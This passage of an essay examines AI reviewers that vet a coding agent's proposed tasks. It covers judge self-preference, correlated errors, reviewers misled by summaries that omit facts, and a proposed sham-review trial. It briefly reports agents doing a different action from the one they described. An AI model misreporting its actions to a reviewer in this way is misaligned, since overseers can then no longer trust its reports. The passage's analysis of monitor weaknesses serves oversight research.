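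A model that misunderstood a problem while writing the code may misunderstand it again while reviewing, which could produce such results without favoritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this on questions the judging model had answered wrongly. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge still voted for it. Uncertainty about the question explained an average of 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference. Most of the models they tested were older and smaller than current ones.

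The shop's owner ends up with an unneeded refactor whether the reviewer favors its own model's work or shares the proposer's misunderstanding, but the two problems need different remedies. Hiding who wrote a proposal can reduce favoritism but doesn't correct a shared misunderstanding. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding which model wrote an answer removed only about 8 percent of the judges' bias toward their own answers.

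AI judges also favor models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade answers from 39 others without access to the correct solutions. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes overlapped with its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent, although the Qwen model had scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51 percent.

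*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference in four families of open-weight models. A judge supported answers from its own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than judges from other families supported the same answers. Text from a related model was also easier for the judge to predict, and this familiarity statistically accounted for 61 percent of the effect. A reviewer might therefore favor a refactor partly because the proposal is written as the reviewer would have written it.

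### Reading the file or examining the patient

A reviewer that sees only the proposer's summary will miss any fact the summary omits, even if the two have completely different blind spots. Suppose the shop's agent proposes a refactor because the tax rules appear in several places, but leaves out that nobody has edited them for three years. The reviewer can't tell that the refactor would save little work.

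Let a be the share of unneeded tasks for which the summary omits the deciding fact. If the reviewer misses all of those and a share m of the rest, the total miss rate is a + (1 − a)m. With a at 30 percent and m at 20 percent, the reviewer misses 44 percent of unneeded tasks. Even a large panel of independent reviewers would still miss at least 30 percent if they all read the same summary.

The omission can be unintentional. In the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent agent error was carrying out a different action from the one the agent described.

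An insurer's reviewer has a similar disadvantage, because a surgeon's file contains what the surgeon chose to record. A second surgeon can bend the patient's knee and ask how far she can walk. Payers accepted the weaker method of reading the file partly because an examination takes another doctor's time and requires another trip by the patient. An AI reviewer can open the whole project with little computing, so it has much less reason to rely on a summary.

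Models are particularly weak at detecting omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and some by deleting parts of it. The best of 11 AI systems and settings found 71 errors, and all 11 together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. Litvak removed one paper's statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures, and no system flagged either omission. Litvak did not check how many of the systems' other criticisms were false.

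OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* compares a GPT-5 reviewer that saw only the proposed changes with one that could also read the whole project and run code. The second caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed code, and 46 percent of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by the agent led to changes, compared with 53 percent of its comments on human code. When OpenAI gave the reviewer less computing power, its ability to find known problems fell faster on the agent's code than on human code. Shared blind spots could explain both results, but the two kinds of code may also contain different kinds of problems.

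Access helps only if the reviewer looks in the right place. Medicare Advantage reviewers refused care for lack of documents that were already in the file. Some facts about whether the work is needed are not in the code. For example, the shop's owner may plan to replace the whole website next spring. The reviewer would have to ask the owner about this, much as a second surgeon questions the patient.

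### People as reviewers

A human engineer is likely to make different mistakes from a language model, but people often overlook errors in an agent's work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes an experiment in which people supervised an AI assistant that planned and carried out everyday tasks. Some participants missed flaws in its plans, and the researchers thought this might be because the wrong steps sounded convincing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined how programmers oversee a coding agent. In preliminary research with 12 people, participants could recall times when they had checked an AI's work too little. They often hadn't realized it at the time, and a user who believes she has reviewed a plan has no reason to ask for another opinion.

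Better displays may mainly save time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors in a detailed list of the agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

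A court can issue a default judgment when the defendant does not respond, provided the claim meets certain requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked those requirements more accurately and in 24 to 34 percent less time with an AI assistant that cited evidence in the case documents. This task suits an AI critic unusually well because the law fixes the requirements and a reviewer can quickly look up a cited passage. A critic of the shop's refactor could similarly cite the project's editing history, but the owner would still have to decide how much tidier code was worth.

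Time savings of this size could determine whether human review is worth its cost. Suppose an engineer spends half an hour, worth $50, reviewing each proposed refactor. One proposal in five is unneeded and would waste $400, and the engineer catches half of the unneeded ones. Review then saves an average of $40 per proposal but costs $50. If an AI critic made the engineer 30 percent faster without lowering accuracy, the cost would fall to $35, and review would be worthwhile.

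### Remedies and their weaknesses

The simplest remedy is to have a model from another developer review the tasks. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, AI judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. If the proposer and reviewer each miss 20 percent of unneeded tasks, the lower correlation would reduce the share they both miss from 12.5 to 9.4 percent. But Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between leading models from different developers (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40).

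A reviewer's ability may matter at least as much as whether it is a different model from the proposer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. Two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent. That was not significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews found, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

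In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write solutions to 116 programming problems and revise each other's solutions without running them.

| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review greatly improved GPT-5.5's solutions, but GPT-5.5's review broke 13 of Claude's correct solutions and fixed only three wrong ones. Claude's review raised the average cost of a GPT-5.5 solution from 19 to 44 cents and the time from 39 to 112 seconds.

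A much weaker model's errors may be more independent of the proposer's, but it will also flag more good proposals. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the errors of leading models and small open-weight ones. With the formula adjusted for unequal error rates, a small model would catch about 44 of a leading model's 80 errors in 1,000 choices, compared with 32 for a second leading model. The small model would also wrongly flag about 304 correct choices, compared with 32 for the second leading model.

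A second remedy is a reviewer with no stake in how much work the agent does. A supplier that bills by usage earns money from both the refactor and its review, so the owner could hire a separate firm for a fixed fee. This resembles the rule that barred consultants from operating on the patients they reviewed. Paying the firm a share of the savings instead would give it a reason to refuse useful work. But a financially independent firm may build its product on the same model as the agent, and a fixed fee gives it little reason to examine each case closely.

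In Litvak's test, a specialized commercial reviewer called Refine.ink found only 57 of the 100 errors, but it caught more of the errors that the best single model had missed than any other system did. It cost about $8.77 per error found, compared with about four cents for the leading general models.

In random audits, experts would examine a sample of tasks, including those that the agent and the reviewer both supported. Some of these may be mistakes that both made, which no disagreement would bring to light. Developers can also use the experts' judgments as trusted answers to measure how much two models' errors overlap. When Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped with those of the other judges or the model under review, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher than with a simple majority vote.

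Audits are expensive, however, and they usually find an unneeded task after the agent has completed it. Small samples can miss the problem. If 5 percent of approved tasks are unneeded, an audit of 50 has an 8 percent chance of finding none. Experts may also disagree about whether a task was needed, as surgeons do about operations.

An appeal process would let the user challenge a refusal, which matters because AI reviewers can be too strict as well as too lenient. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that models criticize correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. The appeal should go to a person or a substantially different model, since a copy of the first reviewer would probably repeat the mistake. But appeals correct only wrong refusals. If the agent and the reviewer both miss that a refactor is pointless, the reviewer will approve it and the user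 will have no obvious reason to appeal.

### A sham-review trial for AI agents

Researchers could measure what AI reviewers' decisions add by adapting the 1995 New York trial, in which half of the patients' requests were approved automatically. Coding agents at participating companies would work on copies of real projects. Researchers would randomly assign each session to one of three groups, and the agents could propose large tasks in all three.

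| Group | What the agent is told | What happens to its proposals |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Nothing about a reviewer | All go ahead |
| Sham review | An independent reviewer will judge each proposal | All go ahead |
| Real review | An independent reviewer will judge each proposal | Only those the reviewer approves go ahead |

As in New York, comparing real with sham review would isolate the effect of the reviewer's decisions. Adding a group without review would show whether agents propose better tasks when they expect review. Every group would keep the ordinary safety checks, and the companies would know that some approvals were automatic, so that nobody relied on the automatic ones.

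Engineers would judge whether each task had been worth doing, without knowing which group it came from. They would draw on trials of later changes to both the old and new code. The main outcome would be the share of proposals that led to completed but unneeded work. The researchers would also count useful tasks that the reviewer stopped.

The reviewer could also secretly record a verdict on each proposal in the sham group. Because every task there would go ahead, the engineers could examine those the reviewer would have refused. They could then measure what share of unneeded tasks the reviewer catches and what share of needed ones it wrongly rejects. Second-opinion programs could not measure either share. *ReplayRCA* (2026) applies a related method, counterfactual replay, to an AI supervisor that decides whether to let an agent take irreversible actions in a simulated back office.

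The less independent the reviewer, the larger the trial would need to be. If 20 percent of proposals are unneeded, a reviewer that caught 80 percent of them (r = 0 in the first table) would reduce completed unneeded tasks from 20 to 4 percent of proposals. A trial with about 60 proposals per group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect. If the reviewer caught only 32 percent (r = 0.6), the trial would need about 530 proposals per group for the same chance, and more if many proposals came from the same projects.

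In New York, refusals in one group may have affected proposals in another. A trial of an AI agent can prevent this if the agent starts every session without memory of earlier verdicts and the developer keeps the verdicts out of its training until the trial ends. To measure the lasting effect of review, researchers could then train one copy of the agent on real verdicts and another on automatic approvals, and compare what the two copies propose when neither expects a reviewer.
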